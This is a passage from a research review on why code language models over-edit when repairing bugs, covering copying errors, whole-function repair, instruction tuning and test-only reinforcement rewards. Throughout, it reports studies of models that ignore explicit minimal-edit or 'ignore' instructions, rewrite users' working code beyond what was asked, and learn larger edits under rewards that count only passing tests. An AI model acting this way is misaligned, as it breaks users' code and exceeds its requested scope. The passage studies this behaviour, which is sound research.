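Yang and colleagues give a real example from a Java project. A loop stopped at the first unsuitable option because it used "break" where it needed "continue", so fixing it required changing only one word. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, a small open model, instead reworded the loop's condition, moved the call that added an option into a different branch and edited the comment. Its version failed the tests. After ordinary fine-tuning on repairs, the model fixed the bug but also added a check for missing or empty text.

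### How likely the copy is to stay intact

Assume that at each of the 108 correct tokens there is a 1% chance that the model departs from the old code, given that it has copied everything so far. The chance of an intact copy is then

0.99¹⁰⁸ ≈ 0.34

A model that copies each token correctly 99% of the time makes an unwanted change in about two out of three attempts to copy 108 tokens. Doubling the number of tokens lowers its chance of an intact copy to 11%. With 99.9% reliability, the chance of copying 108 tokens intact is 0.999¹⁰⁸, or about 90%.

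The copying calculation resembles a well-known argument that language models must fail at long answers, because a 1% error rate per token leaves only a 37% chance of getting 100 tokens right. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that errors aren't independent and that some tokens are much riskier than others. Their first objection doesn't affect the copying calculation, because each 1% is already conditional on a perfect copy up to that point, and the calculation ends at the first departure from the original.

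Their second objection does matter. They propose separate error rates for a small number *k* of key tokens and for the other *n* − *k*:

*P*(correct) ≈ (1 − *e*_key)^*k* × (1 − *e*_non)^(*n* − *k*)

In a repair, the key tokens might be the start of the function body, a loop header or a condition, where there are several reasonable ways to continue. If the model has a 10% chance of departing from the original at each of five such places and a 0.01% chance at each of the other 103 tokens, it copies the program without any departures 58% of the time. Nearly all of the risk comes from the five places, so adding a page of routine assignments would hardly change it. Arbuzov and colleagues based their model on other people's findings about text, and they didn't fit it to measurements or apply it to code editing. If it also holds for code editing, over-editing should depend more on the number of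 such places in a program than on the program's length.

A bigger limitation is that the calculation assumes the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it never makes a departure with a probability of 1% when the original token has 99%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite still broke correct programs in the greedy runs by Wang-Lin and colleagues, so unlucky draws can't explain all needless edits. Each time it broke a program, a departure must at some point have had a higher probability than the old code.

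Chance is also a poor explanation for the largest rewrites. One model's five answers to the bug that opens the paper by Zhu and colleagues had a median of 60 inserted lines, so at least three of them inserted 60 lines or more. Random slips may explain an occasional renamed variable in an otherwise faithful copy, but if a model repeatedly inserts 60 lines, its training has made that kind of answer likely. These counts don't show whether this happened in pretraining or later.

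### Where departures begin

The available evidence on how sure a model is when it departs from the old code comes from related tasks. *Verifiers in the Loop* (2026) examined programs that a model had translated from one language to another and that needed a correction before the point of failure. The model's most uncertain token was on the line that needed correcting in only 2 of 45 cases. In 28 cases, the statement containing that token began after that line. The model apparently made the decisive choice with some confidence and became unsure later.

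*Beyond Replacement* (2026) studied a diffusion model, which can revise tokens it has already written. Across 3,024 answers to programming problems, the tokens the model later changed tended to be ones it had been more uncertain about at first. This is compatible with the translation result, because a tendency across thousands of answers doesn't mean that the single most uncertain token marks the right line. Neither result supports trying to find unneeded edits simply by looking for where the model was uncertain.

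Research on how models copy text may also help explain why they rewrite whole programs. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) studied attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some heads copy word for word by finding where the current token appeared before and raising the probability of the token that followed it. Others carry the meaning of a whole word and are important for tasks such as translation. When asked to copy a short Python loop, Llama-3-8B normally copied it exactly. After Feucht and colleagues disabled the 32 strongest word-for-word heads by fixing their output at an average value, the model instead wrote a list comprehension, a more compact Python construction, that kept the meaning of the loop.

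This looks a lot like over-editing. It suggests that when a request mentions a bug, the model might rely less on exact copying and more on meaning, and so write correct code in its own way. But the loop is a single example from a model that the researchers had deliberately impaired, and they weren't studying repair. Testing this would require recording the same heads while an unimpaired model over-edits. *From Observation to Explanation* (2026), a plan for tracing generated code to the parts of a model that produce it, still lists experiments on code models of about this size as future work.

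### D4C and the case for returning whole functions

The main historical test of whether pretraining favours complete programs is D4C, the repair system that Xu and colleagues built in 2024. At the time, researchers usually told the model which hunk was faulty and asked only for its replacement, as in infilling. Xu and colleagues reasoned that models trained on next-token prediction had seen few examples of that task and would do better if they could write the whole function. (This premise is weaker for some later models. Seed-Coder, for one, saw half of its data in an infilling format during the main phase of pretraining.)

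D4C uses a one-shot prompt, which contains one worked example. The prompt starts with a short instruction to act as a debugger. It then gives a handwritten bug report with its corrected program, which is the same for every bug, followed by a report on the new bug in the same layout. The new report includes the faulty function, its documentation, the inputs and expected outputs of the failed tests, and the error messages, but not which lines are wrong. The worked example shows the model that it should reply with a complete function.

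Xu and colleagues first tried D4C on 437 single-function bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real faults in Java projects. A manual check found that D4C, using GPT-4 and 10 samples per bug, correctly repaired 180. ChatRepair, an earlier system that also used GPT-4, had repaired 162 with 100 to 200 samples per bug, even though it was told exactly which blocks of code were faulty. But ChatRepair repaired more bugs in the older part of the collection, 114 to D4C's 84, while D4C repaired more in the newer part, 96 to 48. The systems also differed in more than their output format, and GPT-4 may have seen the projects in training.

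The cleaner comparison used 590 bugs from DebugBench, which GPT-4 had planted in solutions to programming puzzles. Xu and colleagues varied the input and the output separately. The input was either a program with the faulty hunk masked out or a full bug report, and the output was either the hunk or the whole function. They also measured perplexity on Mixtral, an open model, because GPT-4's token probabilities weren't available.

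| Input | Output | Mixtral's perplexity, input and output together | Bugs fixed by Mixtral | Bugs fixed by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked program | Hunk | 2.68 | 168 | 408 |
| Masked program | Whole function | 1.58 | 266 | 460 |
| Bug report | Hunk | 2.64 | 203 | 417 |
| Bug report | Whole function | 1.79 | 347 | 501 |

Both models fixed more bugs when they returned whole functions, whichever input they were given. With the bug report as input, Mixtral's perplexity on the output alone was 8.50 for hunks and 1.39 for whole functions.

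The comparison with bug reports is slightly biased against hunks. The report doesn't include the location for the new code, so Xu and colleagues had Mixtral insert each hunk into the program, and any insertion error would count as a failed repair. The masked programs avoid this problem because the location is known. Whole functions still fixed more bugs there, 52 more for GPT-4 and 98 more for Mixtral, so the benefit was probably real for these models.

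Part of the benefit of returning a whole function may come from the freedom to choose where to make the repair. In one Defects4J bug, the developers had changed two separate conditions. GPT-4, returning the whole function, inserted a single line with the same effect, which made its patch smaller than the developers' own. It failed when Xu and colleagues asked it to fill in only the two places the developers had changed. Their D4C study counted repaired bugs but didn't measure unneeded edits, so the 501 successes could include any mixture of minimal patches and rewrites.

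Earlier work found no consistent advantage for writing out the fixed code. Hu, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Fix Bugs with Transformer through a Neural-Symbolic Edit Grammar*, accepted that corrected code looks more like pretraining text than a list of edits does, but worried that training a model to write out the corrected code would teach it merely to copy. They trained a model to write "insert" and "delete" commands instead. On short methods, it reproduced the developers' fix exactly 24.0% of the time, against 22.6% for CoTexT, which wrote out the corrected method. On longer methods, CoTexT did better, with 15.4% against 13.9%. These models were tiny by current standards, but their results suggest that training on an unfamiliar format can make up for the format's rarity in pretraining.

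### Why low perplexity is weak evidence

Perplexity is an average over tokens, so copied tokens can lower it without the model assigning the repair a higher probability. This weakens the case made by Xu and colleagues, who took the drop from 8.50 to 1.39 as direct confirmation that whole functions suit the training objective. In the 110-token function, the faulty line has ten tokens. If a model writes only that line at a perplexity of 8.5, its total loss is 10 × log 8.5, or about 21.4 nats. If it writes the full function with the same loss on those ten tokens and copies the other 100 with a probability of 0.99 each, the copied tokens add about 1 nat. The average falls to 0.20 nats per token, which is a perplexity of 1.23.

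Copied code can have low perplexity without resembling the training text. Feucht and colleagues found that models can copy lists of random tokens, which resemble nothing in pretraining. Once such a list is in the prompt, a model that copies well assigns high probability to its repetition. Mixtral's perplexity of 1.39 may be low mostly because the old function was in the prompt.

The average also doesn't show which complete answer is more probable, because a longer answer can have a lower perplexity and still be much less likely. At a perplexity of 1.39, the 110-token function has a total negative log-probability of about 36 nats, compared with 21 for the ten-token line, so the line is more than two million times as likely. These lengths are invented, and the order would reverse if the function were shorter than about 65 tokens.

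Comparing the probabilities of one particular function and one particular patch doesn't show which format a model is more likely to use. The probability of a whole-function answer is the sum over all possible functions, and there are vastly more of those than possible one-line patches. In practice, the first few tokens largely determine the format, because they begin either the function's opening line or something that introduces a patch. One could measure the probabilities of these openings under a prompt that leaves the format open. D4C's results don't provide this information because its worked example had already fixed the format.

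A more informative test would measure only the tokens that matter. Arbuzov and colleagues cite research on long texts in which perplexity on the roughly 9% of tokens that depended on distant context closely tracked how well models performed, while perplexity over most tokens had almost no relation to performance. For repair, this would mean measuring the loss on the two corrected tokens, once inside a hunk and once inside a full function. If those two tokens were more probable in the full function, that would give real support to Xu and colleagues' explanation. A test of over-editing would instead measure the probability the model assigns to each of the 108 tokens that should stay the same, and check whether it is already low in the base model or falls only after later training.

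## Evidence that a learned continuation can beat an explicit instruction

To show that a learned continuation beat an instruction, an experiment needs an instruction that clearly rules out what the model wrote, and some sign that the model understood the instruction and could have followed it. A vague request isn't enough, because it may allow the model to rewrite the whole function. Few experiments on code meet all these conditions. The clearest cases come from copying, quotations and puzzles, and many involve models that are now very old.

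### Buggy examples and a request for correct code

Codex was a GPT model that OpenAI trained further on public GitHub code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) reasoned that such a model would match the style of the code in its prompt, including its bugs, even if it could write better code.

Researchers wrote subtly wrong solutions to 30 problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks with tests. The bugs were common ones, such as off-by-one errors and single-character typos, and the code often ran without errors. Codex then attempted 158 HumanEval problems. Each prompt included either three examples with correct solutions, three with subtly wrong solutions, or no examples. Some prompts also included a comment just before the new task that read "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs".

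Codex wrote worse code when its prompt contained buggy examples than when it contained correct ones. Adding a comment that asked for correct code helped a little but didn't close the gap, which grew with the size of the model. If the buggy examples had merely confused Codex, we might have expected the gap to shrink in larger versions.

Chen and colleagues called this misalignment, which they defined as giving the user something unwanted when the model can produce what the user wants and can tell when the user wants it. Codex could write better code, since it did so after correct examples. To argue that it could also recognise the request, they assumed that a little fine-tuning would teach it to detect the comment, but they didn't test this.

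In this experiment, the surrounding code influenced Codex's output more than the instruction did, but Codex had not been trained to follow instructions. The comment containing the instruction was just more text to condition on, and three faulty functions are strong evidence that a fourth will be faulty too. Chen and colleagues also considered whether the model did worse because the input was unfamiliar, but thought this unlikely because GitHub contains many similar bugs.

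The result doesn't apply directly to over-editing. Codex was writing new functions, and it tended towards text that matched the prompt. In a repair, that tendency would favour keeping the user's style, and perhaps the user's bug, so it doesn't obviously explain why a model would add 60 lines.

### Repairs that went beyond the quoted statement

In March 2022, OpenAI released an edit mode for Codex that took a whole program and an instruction and returned an edited program. In *Automated Repair of Programs from Large Language Models*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2022) used it on incorrect Java programs that Codex had written for LeetCode contest problems. They counted a repair as correct only if it passed LeetCode's hidden tests.

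Fan and colleagues tried three instructions. "Fix bug in the program" led to 15 correct repairs, "Fix line N" to 11, and "Fix" followed by the text of a suspicious statement to 16. They think quoting the statement worked better than giving its line number because the text helped the model find the relevant code. But naming a location brought little benefit overall. The plain request did almost as well as the quoted statement, and with it the model repaired four programs that needed changes in several places, compared with two for each of the other instructions.

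In 8 of the 16 successful repairs with a quoted statement, the model edited code outside that statement. The instruction named a place to fix but didn't forbid changes elsewhere, so these edits weren't clearly disobedience. The quoted statement was also only a guess at the bug's location, produced by software that ranks statements by how suspicious they look.

One of the programs was supposed to arrange a list of numbers into a grid, and to return an empty grid if the sizes didn't match. It rejected lists that were too short but accepted lists that were too long. The instruction quoted the header of the outer loop, but the header was correct, and no sensible edit to it alone would have fixed the program. Codex moved the size check out of the loop and corrected the check's condition.

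Fan and colleagues therefore treat this flexibility as a strength. Older repair tools edited only the line they were given, so they failed when it was the wrong line. The eight repairs are good evidence that a model can work out what a user wants from a poor instruction, but they are hardly evidence that a learned continuation overrode the instruction. All eight were also successes, so they don't show how often the same freedom led to needless edits.

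A different failure in the same study looks more like a familiar answer displacing the requested one. For a task called "minimumOperations", Codex wrongly used dynamic programming, a method that builds a solution from the answers to smaller subproblems. Fan and colleagues suspect that other GitHub programs with the same function name led Codex to this method. But Codex may have been unable to produce the right algorithm even without their influence.

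### Correcting text that should stay as it is

Better evidence of overriding comes from a public contest for tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winners from 99 entries. In one winning task, Resisting Correction, the prompt contained an instruction to repeat the input and examples of sentences repeated exactly, followed by a sentence with something odd in it, such as the misspelling "prios". The task compared the probabilities the model gave to "prios" and "priors" as the next word of the copy. Small models usually gave the misspelling the higher probability, as instructed. Larger models more often gave the correction the higher probability, although in some model families the trend partly reversed at the largest sizes.

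In another winning task, Memo Trap, models were asked for a quotation ending in the word "heavy" and given the opening "Absence makes the heart grow", whose familiar ending is "fonder". Most model families got steadily worse with size, and GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model.

People find these instructions easy to understand, and human checkers agreed with the intended answer in every example they saw. Inability probably doesn't explain the failures on Resisting Correction either, because much smaller models could copy the misspelling. Memo Trap is harder to interpret, since a model could write "fonder" and still plan to end the sentence with "heavy". A third task, which asked for a sequence alternating between A and B but "ending unexpectedly", was more ambiguous still. After A, B, A, B, A, most large models never chose another A, but McKenzie and colleagues accept that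 "unexpectedly" could have been clearer.

Training models to be helpful didn't reliably solve the problem. On the Resisting Correction task, scores fell more steeply with model size in two families that had been further trained on human ratings. This suggests that such training can strengthen the tendency to correct. Anthropic had trained one of those families on a chat format that the test didn't use, which may have affected its scores.

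When a model copies a function to fix a bug in it, it may similarly replace the user's text with a more common version if the code has an oddly named variable or an old-fashioned loop.

But in a repair request, the user also tells the model that something in the text is wrong, so the model can't simply copy it and has to decide which oddities are faults. The contest tasks also set the instruction against one very common word or phrase, whereas a user's private function usually has no single well-known version for the model to reproduce instead. Most importantly, adding input checks to ordinary code is a much larger departure than swapping one word for another, so the contest results could help explain a renamed variable but do little to explain why a model would insert a whole block of validation.

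### When copying itself goes wrong

Models sometimes fail to preserve text for reasons unrelated to a preference for different text. In *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025), models copied passages from new scientific papers perfectly but made mistakes on randomised Lorem Ipsum, the mock Latin that designers use as filler. Nearly all the mistakes came at tokens that appeared more than once in the passage with different text after them. A model that copies by finding an earlier appearance of the current token has several places to continue from in these cases. Programs repeat names and symbols constantly, so a model might alter or skip a line for the same reason.

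Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, asked models to explain a piece of Python code and then reproduce it exactly. Models across families and sizes made frequent errors on this and three other copying tasks. Sometimes they wrote a plausible but wrong token in the middle of a passage. Other times they copied correctly but continued past the requested end, a small form of over-completion.

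To see how close these errors were, Zhang and colleagues looked at the scores that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gave to possible next tokens. For each source token *x*, they calculated

margin = score(*x*) − highest score of any other token

Correctly copied tokens usually scored well above the alternatives. When a model chose a wrong token in the middle of a passage, the right one tended to be only slightly behind. When it copied past the end of the passage, the next source token tended to be only slightly ahead. A small learned adjustment to these close calls, without changing the model, raised the rate of exact copies by about 35% in relative terms across three small models.

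Like the random slips discussed earlier, near-misses of this kind could explain a stray change but not dozens of inserted lines.

*Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on copying 1,000-letter strings. Each string repeated a run of 4 to 10 a's and b's, with some letters then flipped at random. A wrong letter in the copy could mean that the model had restored the pattern, as in *Resisting Correction*, or that it had lost its place among nearly identical blocks. Ordinary code is far more varied, so difficulty with these strings is weak evidence about how models repair code.

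### How the same pressure can leave a bug in place

If a model favours likely text, it will sometimes change too little. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, gave models the opening lines of a function and asked for the rest. One function tracks a bank balance and reports whether it ever falls below zero. In the altered opening, a plus has become a minus:

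```
def below_zero(operations):
    balance = 0
    for op in operations:
        balance -= op
```

Dinh and colleagues made 1,896 program openings that each contained a flipped operator. When four models completed the original openings, their programs passed the tests 41–55% of the time. With the altered openings, the pass rate fell to 0.5–3.1%, which was worse than the 4–9% they achieved with no opening lines.

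Dinh and colleagues examined the best model's failures and found that in 90% of them, it had written the same code as it did after a correct opening. That code would have been right for the original function, but after the flipped operator it left the program broken.

However, the models had little chance of succeeding, because they could only add text after the bug and nobody had told them about it. They sometimes compensated in later lines, but they couldn't turn the minus back into a plus. Their failure shows how strongly a usual continuation can persist when the code before it changes, but the models didn't override any instruction.

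Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Joint Rewriting and Completion of Code*, tested CodeGen-2B, one of the same models, on the same bank-balance function. When given only the description, it wrote a correct function but named it "neg_balance" and shortened "operations" to "ops". When given the faulty opening, it tried to work around the minus sign and failed. After it was trained to rewrite the opening as well as finish the function, it changed the minus back to a plus and kept the user's names. The small model could therefore learn to correct existing code while keeping the rest of it.

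Making a system more likely to change code can also lead it to break working programs. When Dinh and colleagues also passed CodeGen-2B's finished programs to a separate repair model, the pass rate rose from 3.1% to 23.6% for programs with faulty openings, but fell from 54.9% to 27.7% for those with sound openings.

A model can also reproduce a bug that isn't in its prompt. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) used 546 real bugs from Defects4J and gave models only the code before each faulty line. They then compared the next line each model wrote with the buggy and corrected versions. GPT-4o's line exactly matched the correction in 151 cases and the bug in 152. Gemma-7B, a much smaller model, exactly reproduced only 18 of the bugs.

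Guo and colleagues interpret the exact matches as signs of memorisation, which is plausible for well-known public projects. But a competent developer had once written each buggy line at that point in the code, so some would be likely continuations even for a model that had never seen the project. The prompt asked only for a continuation and didn't mention a bug. Guo and colleagues add that reasoning models did well on the task but were too slow for autocomplete.

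A preference for likely code can therefore lead a model to change too little or too much. It may keep a faulty line because that line is what usually comes next, or replace a user's correct line because it is unusual.

### Conflicts between instructions and habits in recent models

Current models are much better at using information that contradicts what they learned. One of the 2023 contest tasks redefined π as 462 and asked for its first digit. In more than half of the model families, the largest model did no better than chance. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) tests a similar conflict in translation, where the prompt gives a word a different meaning from the one the model learned. In the four of five prompt versions where the supplied meaning applied, GPT-5.5 without reasoning used it about 98% of the time.

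In the remaining version, GPT-5.5 was instructed to ignore the supplied meaning but still used it in 29% of trials. With medium reasoning, this fell to zero. Reasoning had the opposite effect on two smaller open models, raising use of the supplied meaning across all trials from 57% to 98.6% for Qwen3-8B and from 88% to 99.6% for Qwen3-32B. One trial in five included the instruction to ignore that meaning, so with reasoning, even Qwen3-8B must have disregarded the instruction in at least 93% of those trials. In these cases, as in the Codex experiment, the text that overrode the instruction was in the prompt, and pretraining had taught the models a different answer.

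Reasoning can also lead a model back to a familiar solution. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) altered 84 mathematics problems and 80 logic puzzles so that the usual method no longer worked or was needlessly complicated. One puzzle described a pair of rabbits as "permanently infertile", so their number would never grow. A reasoning model interpreted this as meaning temporarily infertile and produced the Fibonacci sequence, the answer to the well-known version. When another prompt stated that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs, the model treated the statement as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.

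Jang and colleagues tried to separate overriding from misunderstanding. A second language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each answer and judged whether the reasoning had taken in the altered condition. They then calculated accuracy only over the answers that had:

accuracy when understood = (answers that understood the condition and were correct) / (answers that understood the condition)

The table shows the puzzle results. DeepSeek V3 and R1 are separate models, while the others each have an optional extended reasoning mode.

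| Model | Accuracy when understood, without reasoning | Accuracy when understood, with reasoning | Condition understood, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 74.3% | 38.3% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 74.2% | 38.5% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 66.2% | 51.7% | 97.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.0% | 65.9% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.1% | 69.4% | 94.1% |

With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B recognized the altered condition almost every time, but most of those answers were still wrong. The altered puzzles were easier than the originals, so lack of ability probably doesn't explain the errors. This is much better evidence of an override than the Codex experiment, although it relies on one language model to judge what another understood. The effect also varied widely, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly showed it.

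A firmer instruction helped only somewhat. On altered problems from a mathematics competition, Jang and colleagues tested three versions of a reminder that the problem contained no typos and that the model must follow it as written. When Qwen3-32B understood the altered condition, the reminders raised its accuracy from 33% to between 38% and 45%, with margins of error of about 7 or 8 points. Cutting its reasoning short raised this figure to 54%, but lowered its accuracy on the original problems from 75% to 31%.

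The models in this study are more than a year old, and none of the tasks involved code. Still, distrust of the input would fit Zhu and colleagues' suggestion that one small error can lead a model to doubt the lines around it. In their measurements, longer reasoning didn't consistently make repairs larger, even though it would give a model more opportunity to develop such doubts.

The strongest evidence of an override in code repair is still the Precise Debugging Benchmark, in which models produced some working repairs by regenerating the whole program, despite being asked for minimal edits. Unlike Jang and colleagues' puzzle study, the benchmark didn't check whether the models had understood the limit on edits. It can't show that pretraining was responsible either, because these models had also been trained to answer requests.

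## How instruction tuning and test-based rewards add to the problem

Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning could each teach a model to rewrite whole programs, or strengthen a habit it picked up in pretraining. Vague requests and memorised solutions might also contribute. The table lists what we would expect to see if each explanation accounted for much of the problem.

| Possible cause | Expected result |
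|---|---|
| Pretraining on whole files | The base model already makes oversized repairs |
| Instruction data whose answers are complete programs | Unrequested code increases after instruction tuning |
| Rewards that count only passing tests | Repairs get larger during reinforcement learning, even as more of them pass |
| Requests that leave the scope open | Asking for minimal edits removes most of the surplus |
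| Memorised solutions | Edit precision changes sharply when an unfamiliar program replaces a familiar one |

Several of these causes could operate together, so evidence for one doesn't rule out the others.

### Instruction data and surplus code

A typical instruction-tuning example pairs a request, such as "Write a function that sorts a list of strings by length", with code that carries it out. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers have produced such pairs in bulk. For Code Alpaca, a strong language model expanded a small set of handwritten requests into a large collection. For WizardCoder, a model rewrote simple requests into more complex ones. For Magicoder, a model invented requests to match snippets of real open-source code. Such data probably gives a model far more practice at writing new code than at changing one line of someone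 else's.

Some developers do include edits. Mishra, Stallone and colleagues (2024), in *Granite Code Models*, tuned IBM's Granite models on GitHub commits in 92 programming languages, together with synthetic coding requests and mathematics problems. But they also dropped infilling, the pretraining exercise that most resembles a local edit. Their training loss was

loss = *α* × (next-token loss) + (1 − *α*) × (infilling loss),

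with *α* set to 0.5 in pretraining and 1 in instruction tuning. The tuned models therefore stopped practising a task in which the surrounding code has to stay as it is.

Instruction tuning made the Granite models better at fixing bugs. The 8-billion-parameter version repaired 29.6% of a set of small buggy functions before tuning and 40.4% afterwards. Mishra and colleagues measured surplus code, or ExcessCode, only in tuned models, using the tasks from *Can It Edit?*. With terse instructions, each Granite model had less than a fifth of the ExcessCode of any CodeLlama or CodeGemma model they tested. With detailed instructions, CodeLlama-34B had the least. The commits in Granite's tuning data may have helped, but the model families differ in too many other ways to tell.

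Chang and colleagues came closer to a before-and-after test by comparing the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven open models from the Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder families. In one task, the model had to fill in a single missing line of a short Python function. Two of the researchers sorted 50 failures per model by cause. Surplus code caused 10% of the failures in the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and 48% in the tuned version. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the share rose from 42% to 94%.

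For Qwen, tuning raised the number of failures caused by surplus code as well as their share. The base version failed on 29% of the problems and the tuned version on 38%, so surplus code spoiled roughly 3% of all answers before tuning and 18% after. The same calculation is harder for DeepSeek-Coder because its reported results conflict. Its overall score on this task fell from 68% to 47%, but in the paper's problem-by-problem comparison, the tuned version solved 81 problems that the base version missed and missed only 37 that the base version solved.

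An automatic check of all infilling answers, including successful ones, avoids this difficulty. The share of DeepSeek-Coder's answers that contained a function or class declaration rose from about 1% in the base versions to between 13% and 17% in the tuned ones. But on a harder infilling benchmark in four programming languages, surplus code caused 22% of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's failures both before and after tuning.

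These results fit the idea that instruction tuning teaches models to give fuller answers than the task needs. But the prompts used markers from pretraining to show where the gap was, and a tuned model may have rarely seen them since. Some of the extra output could come from this unfamiliar format, which wouldn't affect someone who pastes a function into a chat window.

Chang and colleagues also tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B themselves on about 185,000 of Magicoder's public examples and tested it at 12 points during training. Its average infilling score was 66.1 before tuning and 64.6 over the second stage. Qwen's own tuned version averages about 61 on the same benchmarks, so ordinary public instruction data seems to explain only part of the drop. The rest may come from the larger scale of Qwen's training or from something in its unpublished data. The researchers didn't count surplus code in these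 intermediate versions.

### How a reward for passing tests can favour rewriting

Reinforcement learning from test results often uses a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Each repair gets a reward *R* of 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. The training program then calculates an advantage for each repair *i* by comparing it with the model's other attempts at the same bug:

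*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of *R*) / (standard deviation of *R*)

Training makes a repair's tokens more likely if the repair's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Every token in the repair gets the same advantage, so an unneeded input check in a passing repair gets as much credit as the corrected operator.

Suppose a model tries to fix a bug eight times, with four small patches and four rewrites. One patch and three rewrites pass. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each passing repair has an advantage of 1 and each failing repair −1. The advantages add up to −2 for the patches and 2 for the rewrites. Training will make the model rewrite more often, although the reward doesn't depend on the size of the edit.

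Rewrites might well pass more often than patches when a model struggles to find the bug, because it can rewrite the program without locating the faulty line. It only has to solve the task in the description, which it has practised extensively. If patches passed more often, the same calculation would favour patching. If all eight attempts passed, every advantage would be zero, and the reward would not favour changing one line over changing sixty. GRPO usually also penalises the model for drifting far from its starting point in training, but that penalty doesn't measure how much of the user's code the model changes.

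In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 repairs for each training task from two small Qwen3.5 models before training them. Smaller edits were, if anything, slightly more likely to pass the tests, with correlations of only 0.13 and 0.14. The worked example therefore can't be the full explanation for these models, at least at the start of training. The reward does little to restrain large edits, but it is less clear why they grow in practice.

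### Training on correctness alone

*QiMeng-PRepair* provides the strongest evidence that pretraining alone doesn't explain the problem. It trained two Qwen2.5-Coder models with GRPO on 10,242 buggy Python programs or 11,200 buggy Verilog programs, using a reward that depended only on correctness. The table shows how the models did on separate test sets before and after this training. The fix_1@1 metric counts a repair only if it passes and changes no more lines than the reference. Dividing it by Pass@1 gives the share of passing repairs that stayed within that limit.

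| Model and language | Pass@1 | fix_1@1 | Passing repairs within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, Python | 86.3% → 89.8% | 60.7% → 47.4% | 70% → 53% |
| 7B, Verilog | 57.4% → 68.4% | 36.7% → 8.5% | 64% → 12% |
| 3B, Python | 53.8% → 80.5% | 33.7% → 34.3% | 63% → 43% |
| 3B, Verilog | 45.9% → 47.9% | 34.1% → 18.6% | 74% → 39% |

In all four cases, training made working repairs more likely to exceed the reference. This was true even of the 3B model in Python, whose fix_1@1 barely changed. The model passed far more tests after training, but a smaller share of its working repairs stayed within the limit.

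Pretraining can't explain this change, because the pretrained model was the same and only the later training differed. Extra training alone doesn't explain it either, because a parallel run with the same programs and settings, but with a penalty for large edits, raised the 7B model's fix_1@1 in Python to 81.6%.

The habit also carried over to Verilog, which was not part of the training. After correctness-only training on Python, the 7B model's pass rate on Verilog tests fell from 57.1% to 48.8%, and its fix_1@1 on Verilog fell from 36.4% to 10.9%. The model had apparently learned a general tendency to make larger edits without getting better at repair in general.

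One of the Python bugs shows how a rewrite can remove working code. The function takes a number as text and rounds it to the nearest integer, rounding halves away from zero. The buggy version handled trailing zeros and empty text correctly but had swapped "floor" and "ceil", so the minimal patch changes two lines. The model trained only for correctness replaced the whole body. Its shorter version rounds −14.5 to −14 instead of −15 and crashes on empty text.

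Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on correctness alone. Its working repairs had an average excess edit distance of 0.189, compared with 0.050 when the reward also penalised surplus editing. They don't give a figure for the untrained model on the same test set, but its excess was 0.089 on a related set with exactly one bug per program. This suggests that correctness-only training made the repairs larger, though the two sets aren't directly comparable.

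#### Newer models that already made large edits

In a more recent experiment, Zhan and colleagues trained three newer Qwen models on 5,274 programs from the Precise Debugging Benchmark, using a reward based only on tests, and evaluated them on 1,205 others. They also asked the models to fix 1,512 programs that had no bug, to see how often they left correct code unchanged.

| Model | Tests passed | Edit precision | Lines changed | Correct programs left alone |
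|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 36.5% → 55.1% | 35.8% → 30.0% | 15.3 → 13.8 | 30.6% → 19.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 41.2% → 63.9% | 43.9% → 41.7% | 13.7 → 11.9 | 36.6% → 30.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 72.9% → 76.3% | 49.8% → 43.2% | 7.4 → 7.9 | 31.1% → 26.9% |

Zhan and colleagues found that training with test-only rewards made editing less precise in all three models. They conclude that these rewards are the root cause of over-editing, but the smallest model was already changing 15 lines per program before this training, to fix between one and four faulty lines. The training made that model's edits less precise, but it was not the original source of the problem.

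The two smaller models became less precise even though they changed fewer lines on average and fixed more bugs. They may have made fewer very large failed rewrites while adding slightly more unnecessary changes to ordinary repairs, but the averages aren't enough to confirm this. On the 4B model's training programs, however, its average edit grew from 3.9 to 8.3 lines.

All three models edited correct programs more often after training but broke them less often. The 9B model, for example, broke 18.7% of correct programs before training and 11.4% after. Someone who counted only broken programs would see an improvement and miss the increase in unnecessary edits.

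The large edits at the start don't show whether pretraining was responsible, because Qwen's developers may already have used instruction data and test-based rewards on these models before Zhan and colleagues began.

### How much the request explains

If models over-edit mainly because users leave the scope open, a request for minimal edits should make a large difference, and for some models it does. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* tested models on 500 programs, once with its usual request for minimal edits and once with a prompt that let them debug freely. Without the request for minimal edits, Gemini 2.5 Pro's edit precision fell by 40 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-Coder-480B dropped below 60%, and GPT-5.1-Codex was below 20%.

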